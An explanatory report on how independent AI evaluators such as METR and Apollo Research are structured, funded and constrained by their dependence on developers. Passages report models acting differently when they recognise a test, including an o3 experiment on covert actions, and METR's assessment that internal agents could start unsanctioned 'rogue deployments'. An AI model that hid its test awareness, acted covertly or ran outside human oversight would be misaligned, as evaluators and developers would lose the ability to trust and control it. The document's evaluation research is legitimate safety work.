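# Independent AI observatories and evaluators: legal form, governance and funding

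## What an independent AI evaluator is and what it depends on

An independent AI evaluator is an organisation that tests AI systems, or assesses the practices of the companies that build them, without being part of any of those companies. METR, a nonprofit, measures how much demanding work AI systems can do on their own. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour. The AI Security Institute, a unit of the British government, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. An observatory does related work, but its staff follow a whole field continuously and publish what they find. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, call for this kind of monitoring so that policymakers and the public can understand how AI systems affect politics.

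Evaluators work mostly at the invitation of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies decide who gets access to a model before its release and on what terms, and they often pay for the work. Whether an evaluator can reach and publish a judgement that the developer dislikes depends largely on how the evaluator's founders and funders set it up.

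### Why developers' own tests are not enough

Outside testers examine roughly four things about a model, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They test whether the model can help somebody cause large-scale harm, such as a cyberattack; whether it tends to deceive or to pursue goals nobody gave it; whether its safeguards hold when people try to get round them; and how much more a malicious person can do with the model than without it.

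Developers ask the same questions, with more staff and a better view of the system. The case for outside evaluators rests on two weaknesses in self-assessment identified in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). First, a close-knit team tends to test for the failures it has already imagined. Second, the company that judges whether a model is safe enough also profits from releasing it, so safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Several of these writers work for evaluators, which stand to gain from more outside testing, but they do have evidence for the first weakness. Government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release that the developers then fixed.

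Developers also choose what to report. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that reporting results only with a model's safeguards on, or only with them off, can mislead. With its safeguards on, a model may look harmless until someone finds a way past them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* covers 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources. It found that developers' reporting on social effects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact was sparse and often superficial, and that their reporting on environmental impact was declining.

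Some critics of the developers do not want more evaluators. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* objects that outside testing reverses the burden of proof, since companies carry on until somebody else demonstrates a danger. The British institute acknowledges that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of safety. The objection is fair about what tests can prove, since a tester who finds no danger has not shown that none exists. I think this is a reason to ask developers for more than tests, but not to leave the testing to them.

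### Five kinds of dependence

Suppose Harrow, a twelve-person laboratory, tests whether a new model can help an amateur break into a company's computers. The model completes 11 of 40 tasks. Harrow's staff are honest, and the developer does not ask them to lie.

The developer's fees cover 60% of Harrow's budget, and the contract comes up for renewal every spring. The director has two drafts of the summary, one describing 11 out of 40 as "limited" help and the other as "substantial" help. She could defend either, and she picks "limited". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go to another agency if they did not get the top grade. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*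 (2026) records that the AI Evaluator Forum, a body of outside evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions for independent work, including one on pay that depends on the result. Harrow would meet such a condition because its fee for this job is fixed, but next year's job depends on the result. Donations could reduce its reliance on the developer, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic money as unpredictable and too small for the task.

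An evaluator's need for access affects its judgement at an earlier stage. Harrow had six days with the model, with safeguards on. The testers accurately report that the model failed 29 tasks, but in many of these it refused to help, and they could not find out whether it would otherwise have succeeded. They would like to complain about the six days, but they also want to be invited back. This pressure need not always favour reassuring results, because an alarming result also advertises a powerful product. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used somewhat frightening results to their own advantage by choosing who gets access and which findings to feature in the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model.

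An evaluator also needs permission to publish. The developer's security staff read Harrow's draft and ask it to cut two pages on the most successful attack, because criminals could copy the method. The request is reasonable, but the published report leaves out the most worrying pages. Outsiders can seldom tell how often this happens. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms rarely become public, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

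An evaluator's staff are harder to separate from developers than its budget is. Harrow's lead tester spent four years at the developer and learned there which risks deserve attention, so it never occurs to him to test for the others. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the developers' own employees, and they cite a warning that shared friends and ideas could produce a "monoculture". An opinion article in Fortune (2026) likewise says most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies. The usual remedy is recusal, which removes people from work affected by their conflicts of interest. One proposed rule would recuse anyone who holds shares in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does, but it would not change the outlook that staff bring from a developer.

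Finally, an evaluator depends on legal protection. Harrow's contract permits "standard testing", but the developer's general terms forbid bypassing its safeguards. Harrow's lawyer cannot say which clause would prevail, so the testers skip the attack most likely to succeed and truthfully report that none of the attacks they tried got through. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a workshop held that year, where the researcher Deb Raji named the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers that AI auditors face. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that laws protecting security research need to cover tests for bias and harmful outputs explicitly. Many speakers wanted a "safe harbour", a guarantee that shields good-faith researchers from legal action. Brundage and colleagues would grant it only to evaluators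 who follow established good practice, so that careless ones remain liable.

### Levels of access

The conclusions an evaluator can justify depend on what it has seen. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to study it. They grade model access as black-box (the evaluator can only submit questions and read the answers), grey-box (it can see some of the model's internals) and white-box (it can see all of them).

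An evaluator with only public access uses the product as any customer does. It can report how the released system behaves, but it can say little about what the model could do without its safeguards. Usage limits may prevent it from running enough trials for reliable statistics, and any harm from the release may already have begun by the time it tests. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only this level of access at the end of 2025.

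Evaluators can make a stronger claim when they test an early model with fewer safeguards. Some developers lend them a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and switch off the filters around it. If skilled testers still cannot get dangerous help from that version, they have evidence about its ability and not only its tendency to refuse. The strength of that evidence depends on how skilled they are at drawing the ability out, because nobody can try every possible prompt.

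Reasoning traces are the text a model generates before it answers. They help a tester distinguish a refusal from a real failure. They can also reveal that the model has recognised a test, which matters because some models behave better when they do. Anthropic gave Apollo Research two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. According to the system card, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary testing, but saw so many remarks about being in a test that it did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Resolving such a doubt takes more than reading the traces. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment with OpenAI on its o3 model in which researchers edited the traces. When they removed the reasoning about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from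 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Access to a model's internals can show evaluators more than its text does. Log-probabilities, the likelihoods a model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment, let an evaluator estimate performance from fewer trials. Permission to fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples, lets an evaluator bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. Activations, the numerical states inside the network, can reveal things that never appear in the model's text. Anthropic's staff examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in the visible reasoning. An outsider with only the reasoning traces would have seen the smaller figure. Apollo Research, which makes its money from such evaluations, wants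 outside evaluators to have the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers.

Training records, internal test reports, minutes and staff interviews let an evaluator draw conclusions about the company rather than just the model, such as whether it follows its own safety policy and whether its public claims match its files. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

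Access doesn't help evaluators much unless they have time to use it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise evaluators adequate access, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues observe that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or repeat failed runs. One kind of access also doesn't make up for another. For example, a hidden trigger in a model can be very hard to find from outside, even for someone who has read all the documentation.

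Developers cite security and trade secrets as reasons to limit evaluators' access, and both concerns are legitimate. Researchers have shown that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model in a real attack, and an evaluator that works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Hurel and colleagues point to the risk of stolen passwords and of accounts that stay open after the work ends. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues still think ordinary precautions can probably contain these risks. The model can stay on the developer's servers while the evaluator works through a controlled connection, accounts can expire automatically, and sensitive documents can stay in an on-site reading room. However, the developer has a conflict of interest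 in weighing these risks because it is the company being evaluated.

Evaluators also have information to keep secret, including their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect this information poorly. A developer who sees the questions could train its next model on them, and that model's score would then mean very little.

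### Legal forms

An evaluator's legal form determines who formally controls it. A nonprofit has no owners, and a board governs it. It may charge fees, but the law forbids it to distribute profits. A project under a fiscal sponsor is not a separate legal entity. The sponsor, an established nonprofit, receives the project's grants, signs its contracts and is legally responsible for it. This lets a new group start quickly, but the sponsor has the final say.

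A public benefit corporation is a company with shareholders whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against financial returns. It can raise investment, and its investors usually elect the board. Humane Intelligence, where Kalkar and Chowdhury work, is a public benefit corporation. A university centre belongs to its university, which employs the staff and accepts the research grants. Academic custom favours publication, though a grant agreement may not.

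A government unit is funded by public money and answers to a minister or an agency head. It has less need of developers' fees but is exposed to changes in policy. In 2025, for example, the US government redirected the mandate of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation towards national security. A trust holds money that trustees must spend on a stated purpose. If the trust is irrevocable, the giver cannot take the money back but can decline to add more. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, through an irrevocable trust.

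No legal form rules out dependence on industry. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, sells research to companies at prices meant to match consultants' and uses the profits to fund its public work. It also holds some semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It promises on its *Support Us* page to disclose research sponsorship and data agreements with industry.

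### Who pays for the tests that developers cite

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, attempts to measure how evaluations are funded. It traced all 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations internally, leaving about 166 to other organisations. The same few outside evaluators recurred across developers, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

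A small, recurring set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funded the outside work. The researchers found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than chance allocation alone would produce. If a single foundation changed its priorities, it could therefore affect several evaluators at once, including ones that look independent of each other.

The study describes its mapping as preliminary, and it covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Developers write the system cards themselves, and Brundage and colleagues note that some cards leave outside evaluators unnamed. In the 68% share, a quick benchmark run and a month of adversarial testing each count as one evaluation. Concentrated funding shows where pressure could come from, but not that anyone applied it.

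### Six questions for any evaluator

Money is the easiest dependence to count, and even there the record is patchy. For the others one has to look at charters, contracts and past quarrels, with six questions in hand:

- Who owns the body? A nonprofit may have no owner, but a sponsor, a university or a ministry may still be able to close it.
- Who pays? This includes free use of models and computing credits as well as fees and grants, and it matters how much of the budget would vanish if one payer left.
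- Who appoints its leaders, and who can dismiss them?
- Who grants access, and who can withdraw it? An evaluator with a legal right to see a model stands differently from one that waits for an invitation.
- Who can stop publication? A right to remove trade secrets can shade into control over the findings, depending on who settles disputes.
- What follows an unwelcome finding? The developer may have to fix the problem or delay a release, or it may simply choose a different evaluator next time.

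## METR, a nonprofit that takes access but no money from developers

METR takes no money from the companies whose models it tests. This frees it from the financial pressure on Harrow, the imaginary laboratory, which called a model's help "limited" partly because the developer paid most of its bills. METR still depends on the companies it evaluates for access to unreleased models and internal records, which they mostly give voluntarily. Its record therefore gives a fair idea of how much more neutral an evaluator can become by turning down fees.

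### From a research team to a charity

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, directed ARC. ARC hired Beth Barnes to lead the team, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). She had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and in December it became a separate nonprofit under its present name, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Barnes is now its chief executive.

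While still part of ARC, METR's team tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude. METR called these tests informal pilots or research collaborations, and in 2024 it rejected the view of some outsiders that they were audits. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect a release. It also had too little access for an audit. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the released version, which handled longer texts and solved problems better.

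METR's staff worried about giving the impression that the companies were being overseen. METR did not have official arrangements with every leading developer, though some people supposed that it did and that it would speak up if it saw anything alarming. METR said that it did not need to become an auditor, because its main aim was to develop evaluation methods that governments, companies or other testers could use.

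METR's legal name is Model Evaluation and Threat Research, Inc., according to its lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026). It is an American charity, and donations to it are tax-deductible. The filing summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows revenue of $13.6 million in 2024, with 99.7% from contributions and none from services. METR spent $8.2 million that year and ended it with $5.4 million in net assets, enough to cover about eight months of spending at that rate.

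Public records give less detail about who controls the board. The 2024 filing lists Adam Gleave as an unpaid director. Impala Digital's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a page from a charity-data vendor, lists Barnes, Emma Abele and Rajiv Dattani as board members. All three were paid METR executives in 2024. If the vendor's list is right, the people running METR held several seats on the board that supervised them. That is common in young nonprofits, but it means the board was not very independent of METR's management, even though METR was independent of developers.

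### What METR accepts and refuses

METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction. It was previously open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. Many of these employees hold valuable shares, so under the old rule the staff of the companies METR tests could together have become its largest source of funding.

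METR also receives non-philanthropic support from public bodies and AI developers. It has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, the European Union body that oversees general-purpose AI, to advise on methods for assessing whether people could lose control of AI systems. METR describes this as a small part of its income. It also lists the AI Security Institute as a supporter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon give it access to models and free tokens, the units of model use that customers normally pay for.

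Donations to METR have grown quickly. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. This was METR's share of about $38 million for a joint project with the research institute RAND. In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR told donors that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. On 14 August 2026, METR announced around $71 million in commitments raised over six months, more than five times its total 2024 revenue. It plans to spend the money on work including risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. A commitment can cover several years, so the sum does not show how much METR will receive in any one year.

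In its conflict of interest policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in the relevant report. It thus accepts that some conflicts will remain and leaves readers to judge how much they matter. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes one such disclosure from a METR report, in which METR wrote that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

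METR sets out its principles for company partnerships in its "approach to working with AI companies". The terms it has obtained have improved in steps. It ran its early tests under NDA, and later arrangements required it to submit certain evaluation reports to the company for review and approval. In 2025 it began to ask about things it could not test. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" before the release of GPT-5, and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Later that year METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR thought this review was much closer to proper scrutiny, but it had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust and said that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

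### How the Frontier Risk Report worked

All of these exercises began with one model or one company's document. In its plans for 2026, METR proposed to assess each developer as a whole at regular intervals, whether or not anyone was about to release a model, and to combine the results into a public judgement on the industry. A company may use its strongest systems internally for months before customers see them, so a test timed for a product launch misses that period.

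METR published the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May 2026. The report assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it very hard to stop. It expected that to change substantially within months.

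Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March. METR's lawyers helped it negotiate an agreement with them that set the order of events. First, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning traces. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast its own research was moving.

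METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and could remove or anonymise the rest. After that, METR wrote the public report, which runs to more than 300 pages. No company had the right to approve it. A week before the planned publication, METR sent the participants a draft and told them that it was giving notice, not asking for permission. It made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

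The agreement let a company keep control of its secrets, a reasonable thing to want, but not rewrite METR's conclusions about them. Earlier arrangements had given companies a single right of approval over both. METR called the change "a meaningful improvement", which seems right. Harrow's director would have had less reason to hesitate between her two adjectives if the developer had had no power over the summary.

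However, the order of the steps also protected the companies. Each could withdraw, for any reason and without public notice, at any time before it approved the disclosure of non-public information. If a fifth developer had joined, disliked what it learned and left, the report would still have named the same four companies. A company's bargaining position was therefore strongest while METR was still working out what it could publish, and METR knew that it could lose a participant by pressing too hard.

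METR said it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability", and listed the right of silent exit among the reasons. It opens the report by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers therefore learn whether the evaluator thinks the missing material matters, which most system cards don't tell them. But METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. The companies removed a number of details that supported its main claims, and METR did not mark the gaps.

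METR chose some of the omissions itself, in some cases because an unflattering claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. A careful editor might do the same, but METR described no equivalent filter for flattering claims, and it attributed the omissions to its need for good working relationships with the companies. If only criticism faces this check, the report will favour the companies even when every sentence in it is true.

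METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This probably made it easier to get four competitors into one exercise, but it left readers less able to judge whether one developer was more careful than another. Customers, investors and legislators can put pressure on the worst performer only if they know which one it is, and a finding about the whole industry doesn't identify it.

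METR stood by its conclusions despite these limits and asked for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public in future assessments. It described the work more triumphantly to donors. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) called it the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date and said that the depth of access had let METR set a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. The two accounts are compatible, since one concerns the evidence and the other concerns accountability, but they show that an evaluator without paying clients still has reason to impress its donors.

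### Free tokens and the need to be invited back

The most literal objection to METR's claim of independence is that the free tokens it receives from AI companies are worth money. METR calls them significant and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so they cover costs that donations would otherwise have to meet. It discloses the tokens in the same passage where it says it takes no funding from AI companies, but gives no value for them there. A yearly figure for each company would let readers compare the tokens with the donations.

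Even so, tokens are probably the smaller problem. With $71 million in commitments, METR could buy a good deal of ordinary model use at the public price if a company stopped providing it for free, but it could not buy an unreleased model or the records of how a company monitors its agents. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on the finances of AI safety groups, draws the same distinction and concludes that METR dealt with its dependence on funders but still depends on access.

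METR's account of the pilot supports that conclusion. METR acknowledged that its need for strong relationships with companies had affected the design of the process and smaller judgements, including which redactions it resisted. A reader commented under the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

METR's rules for its staff go further than secrecy requires. METR has six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by animal codenames, even in conversations where both people know which company is involved. These precautions are sensible, and developers would share little without them. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Beyond these precautions, METR's policy tells staff to comment on developers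 only from public information and to avoid sweeping statements about them, such as that no company has anything close to a certain capability, except in official communications. An employee who forms a general view of a developer from private evidence may therefore be able to share it only through a report whose facts that developer has cleared.

In reply, METR can point to criticism it has published. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests for this ability, so the company rested its case mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR published this criticism in May 2026, the same month as the Frontier Risk Report, which had depended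 on Anthropic's cooperation.

After writing its first review, METR expected Anthropic to change the report, so it wrote an updated review to match. METR (2026) released both versions with an appendix on how they differed, and promised a further review if Anthropic's final changes affected METR's opinion. The public could therefore see what METR had thought before Anthropic responded. Publishing both versions takes little effort and protects against quiet pressure, because readers can see any softening between drafts. The Frontier Risk Report has no equivalent, since its company-level reports remain private.

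Gyges finds none of this sufficient. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had named METR in September 2026 as an example of an embedded evaluator and compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that METR had too few staff, was not meaningfully independent and held no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The last point is the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor after a bad report, while METR has no such legal standing at the companies it assesses.

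Two later developments weaken the criticism but don't resolve it. Under terms announced in October 2026, Anthropic gave up any right to block METR's publications and kept only narrow grounds for redaction, on which METR may comment publicly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic предоставила шести исследователям METR доступ уровня сотрудников*. The companies also need evaluators more than they did. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI seeking the support of a few small groups, including METR, during a dispute over whether they can keep their models safe as they grow. A company that has publicly relied on METR's word would find it awkward to deny METR access, but a law would protect that access better.

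### A small circle of donors

METR's *Why donate?* presents a wide range of independent donors as the way it keeps its evaluations trustworthy. Its donors are varied and include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Sijbrandij Foundation and people from the trading firm Jane Street. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* links three other donors, Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has put a lot of money into work on AI risks.

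In September 2026 Kevin Bass, a newsletter writer, accused METR of a conflict of interest in a post that drew nearly five million views. Bass argued that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz held a stake in Anthropic that helped finance two philanthropic bodies, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that these in turn supported METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* described the accusation but did not verify it.

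There is solid evidence that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Forbes reported the move and put the stake's value at $500 million in November 2025. Moskovitz said that their foundation held all of the shares and that they gained nothing personally. Whether the shares went to Coefficient Giving is disputed, since Alexander Berger, who runs it, said they had not. The connection to METR has the weakest support. METR names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving among its donors, although it says there are many others. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave METR's parent, ARC, about $1.5 million in 2022. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes METR's later choice of donors as a deliberate move away from that source.

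A less dramatic but better-supported connection is through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, backs the fund. According to the essay, he also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and attends its board meetings as an observer. METR's rule does not cover this case because Tallinn is an investor, not an employee. The same gap could soon matter much more. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which the essay estimates at up to $37.8 billion in total. METR could not accept gifts directly from them while they work at Anthropic, but the wording of its rule might not exclude their money if they gave it to a pooled fund that later chose METR independently.

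None of this shows that a donor has influenced a finding. The usual argument about concentrated philanthropy is that it gradually shapes which groups survive and which questions they learn to ask. The study of system cards presented at ICML found concentration, and the essay gives examples. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that has worked with METR on investigations, reported $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. It kept paying researchers from its reserves. Its filing does not explain the fall, which may only reflect the timing of grants, but a group whose income varies this much has good reason to pay attention to its funders' preferences. The founder of Coordinal Research, a smaller project, wrote after Coefficient Giving declined his request for $1 million that there was "effectively one big funder".

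The essay's estimate that Coefficient Giving supplies 30 to 40% of tracked money for AI safety needs some caution, because the essay gives $336 million both as the organisation's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011, which cannot both be right. Coefficient Giving's personal ties to Anthropic are clearer. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving's predecessor, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The essay found no evidence that he had influenced grants while at Anthropic, but also no mechanism that would prevent it.

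Groups with such donors do criticise Anthropic. SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, has Tallinn as its main funder and an Anthropic researcher among its advisers. It consistently ranks Anthropic first, but it has lowered the company's score three times, from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. These cuts are evidence that donors are not simply buying good ratings, but they don't settle whether a different funder would have supported a different kind of rating, or none. Critics disagree about how the donors would influence evaluators. Gyges expects METR to be too gentle with Anthropic, while Bass complains, among other things, that the same network spreads exaggerated fears about AI. Donors who worry about catastrophe might well fund evaluators who look closely at extreme risks and take less interest in ordinary harms such as bias or fraud.

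METR is better placed than most recipients to resist pressure from a donor, because it has many donors and the new commitments should allow it to lose one without cutting its work. However, readers cannot easily check how the $71 million divides among them. If one foundation supplied half, the long list of donors would make METR look more independent than it is.

### People who change sides

METR's funding rules don't prevent conflicts of interest that arise from its staff's ties to developers. Barnes came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and the economist Tom Cunningham arrived from OpenAI in 2025. According to Xataka, Joe Benton had just joined from Anthropic and Josh Engels came from DeepMind. Gyges argues that if the law held METR's staff to the independence standard for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from all work on Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated people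 at the client, for example, would normally count as conflicted.

METR has said that it needs staff who might otherwise work at a frontier developer, because companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model and built its safeguards. It therefore has to compete with those developers on pay. Its highest listed salary in 2024 was $243,560. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes was struggling to find enough researchers in 2026, even after the new donations.

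The argument explains why METR employs former insiders, but not why a particular insider should assess a former employer. If new staff had to wait before working on their old company, METR would lose some expertise on each project, but most of its team would still be available. A waiting period would do less about friendships or a shared office. Those ties may become closer as access improves, because the October agreement gives six METR researchers desks and laptops at Anthropic, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

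## Apollo Research, a paid evaluator that became a company

Unlike METR, which refuses such payments, Apollo Research charges the companies whose models it tests. It looks mainly for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a company with outside investors, and a month later it launched a product. It is too early to tell how these changes will affect Apollo's judgement, but bond-rating agencies have taken fees from the companies they rate since the 1970s, and economists have measured how the ratings changed.

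### From sponsored project to company

Apollo started in 2023 as a project of Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that acted as its fiscal sponsor. In *Announcing Apollo Research* (2023), the founders wrote that Apollo might become a nonprofit or a public benefit corporation (PBC), depending on how much philanthropic money was available and whether it had a product that made money and increased safety. They were "wary of the potentially misaligned incentives" of selling audits and would have preferred to rely only on philanthropic or public money.

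By the summer of 2023, Apollo Research had a firmer plan. It told donors that it intended to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) within a year, in *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists* (2023), an application on the funding platform Manifund. Apollo had by then received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from others. It expected a new researcher to cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including computing and overheads. It reported that a software engineer at Anthropic's London office earned £250,000 to £420,000, excluding shares. Marcus Abramovitch, who backed the application, said he would prefer Apollo to become a nonprofit rather than a company selling audits.

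The conversion took two and a half years, during which both grants and fees funded Apollo. In its first year, Apollo developed deception tests under a contract with the British government's institute and advised an AI company on part of its safety policy. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a further grant of $2,178,700. According to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), Apollo had about nine months' spending in reserve, and fundraising was taking time its leaders wanted for research and management. They were still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums every year.

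Apollo Research (2026) announced the conversion on 20 January. It said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It also said that safety research needed to be much larger and that it expected frontier AI safety to become a large market. Philanthropy would still pay for some of its research and governance work.

Donors had paid for much of Apollo's early research, so transferring its intellectual property to the company too cheaply would have used their gifts to subsidize the new shareholders. Apollo sensibly hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the company paid the nonprofit the assessed price. But Apollo chose the valuer and did not publish the price in its announcement. Research methods that have not yet earned much are also hard to price, and the company gained a reputation that grants had helped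 to build. Apollo had not yet decided exactly what would happen to the nonprofit, but said its remaining funds would go to work that fitted its mission, such as building the field of evaluations.

The venture capital firm 50Y led the seed round, Apollo's first sale of shares to investors. Other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said that the round was oversubscribed and that its investors understood and supported its mission. If Apollo needs much more capital, it will have to find more investors, who may care less about the mission.

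### What a mission director can do

Apollo reserved board seats to protect its mission. The board had three seats at the time of the conversion. The third is a "mission seat", and the sixth will be another if the board grows that large. Mission directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and have a special mandate that lets them put the mission first. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who criticised OpenAI's approach to safety after leaving and now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

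The other directors have a looser duty. Apollo's announcement did not name its state of incorporation, but Delaware, where most venture-backed American companies incorporate, has a typical PBC law. It requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. PBC status does not by itself guarantee that the mission comes before profit, a point that The News International's *OpenAI announces restructuring plan to create public benefit corporation, raise capital* makes about OpenAI. Courts give directors wide latitude in balancing these interests, provided that they are informed, have no personal conflict and do not make a decision that no sensible person would approve.

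In a private Delaware company, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce even this balancing duty. The people Apollo's work is meant to protect have no such right, and neither do the donors who funded its early years. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it does not have to publish the report. Shareholders can vote to give up PBC status.

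If a developer offered Apollo a lucrative contract with a clause delaying publication for a year, and two of the three directors wanted to sign, Kokotajlo could argue and vote against it, ask to see the relevant records and have the minutes record his dissent. He could also resign, which journalists would probably notice, though his duty of confidentiality might prevent him from explaining why. His mandate protects him from the complaint that he neglected shareholders, but he has only one vote and could not stop the contract unless the charter gives him a veto. Apollo has announced no such power.

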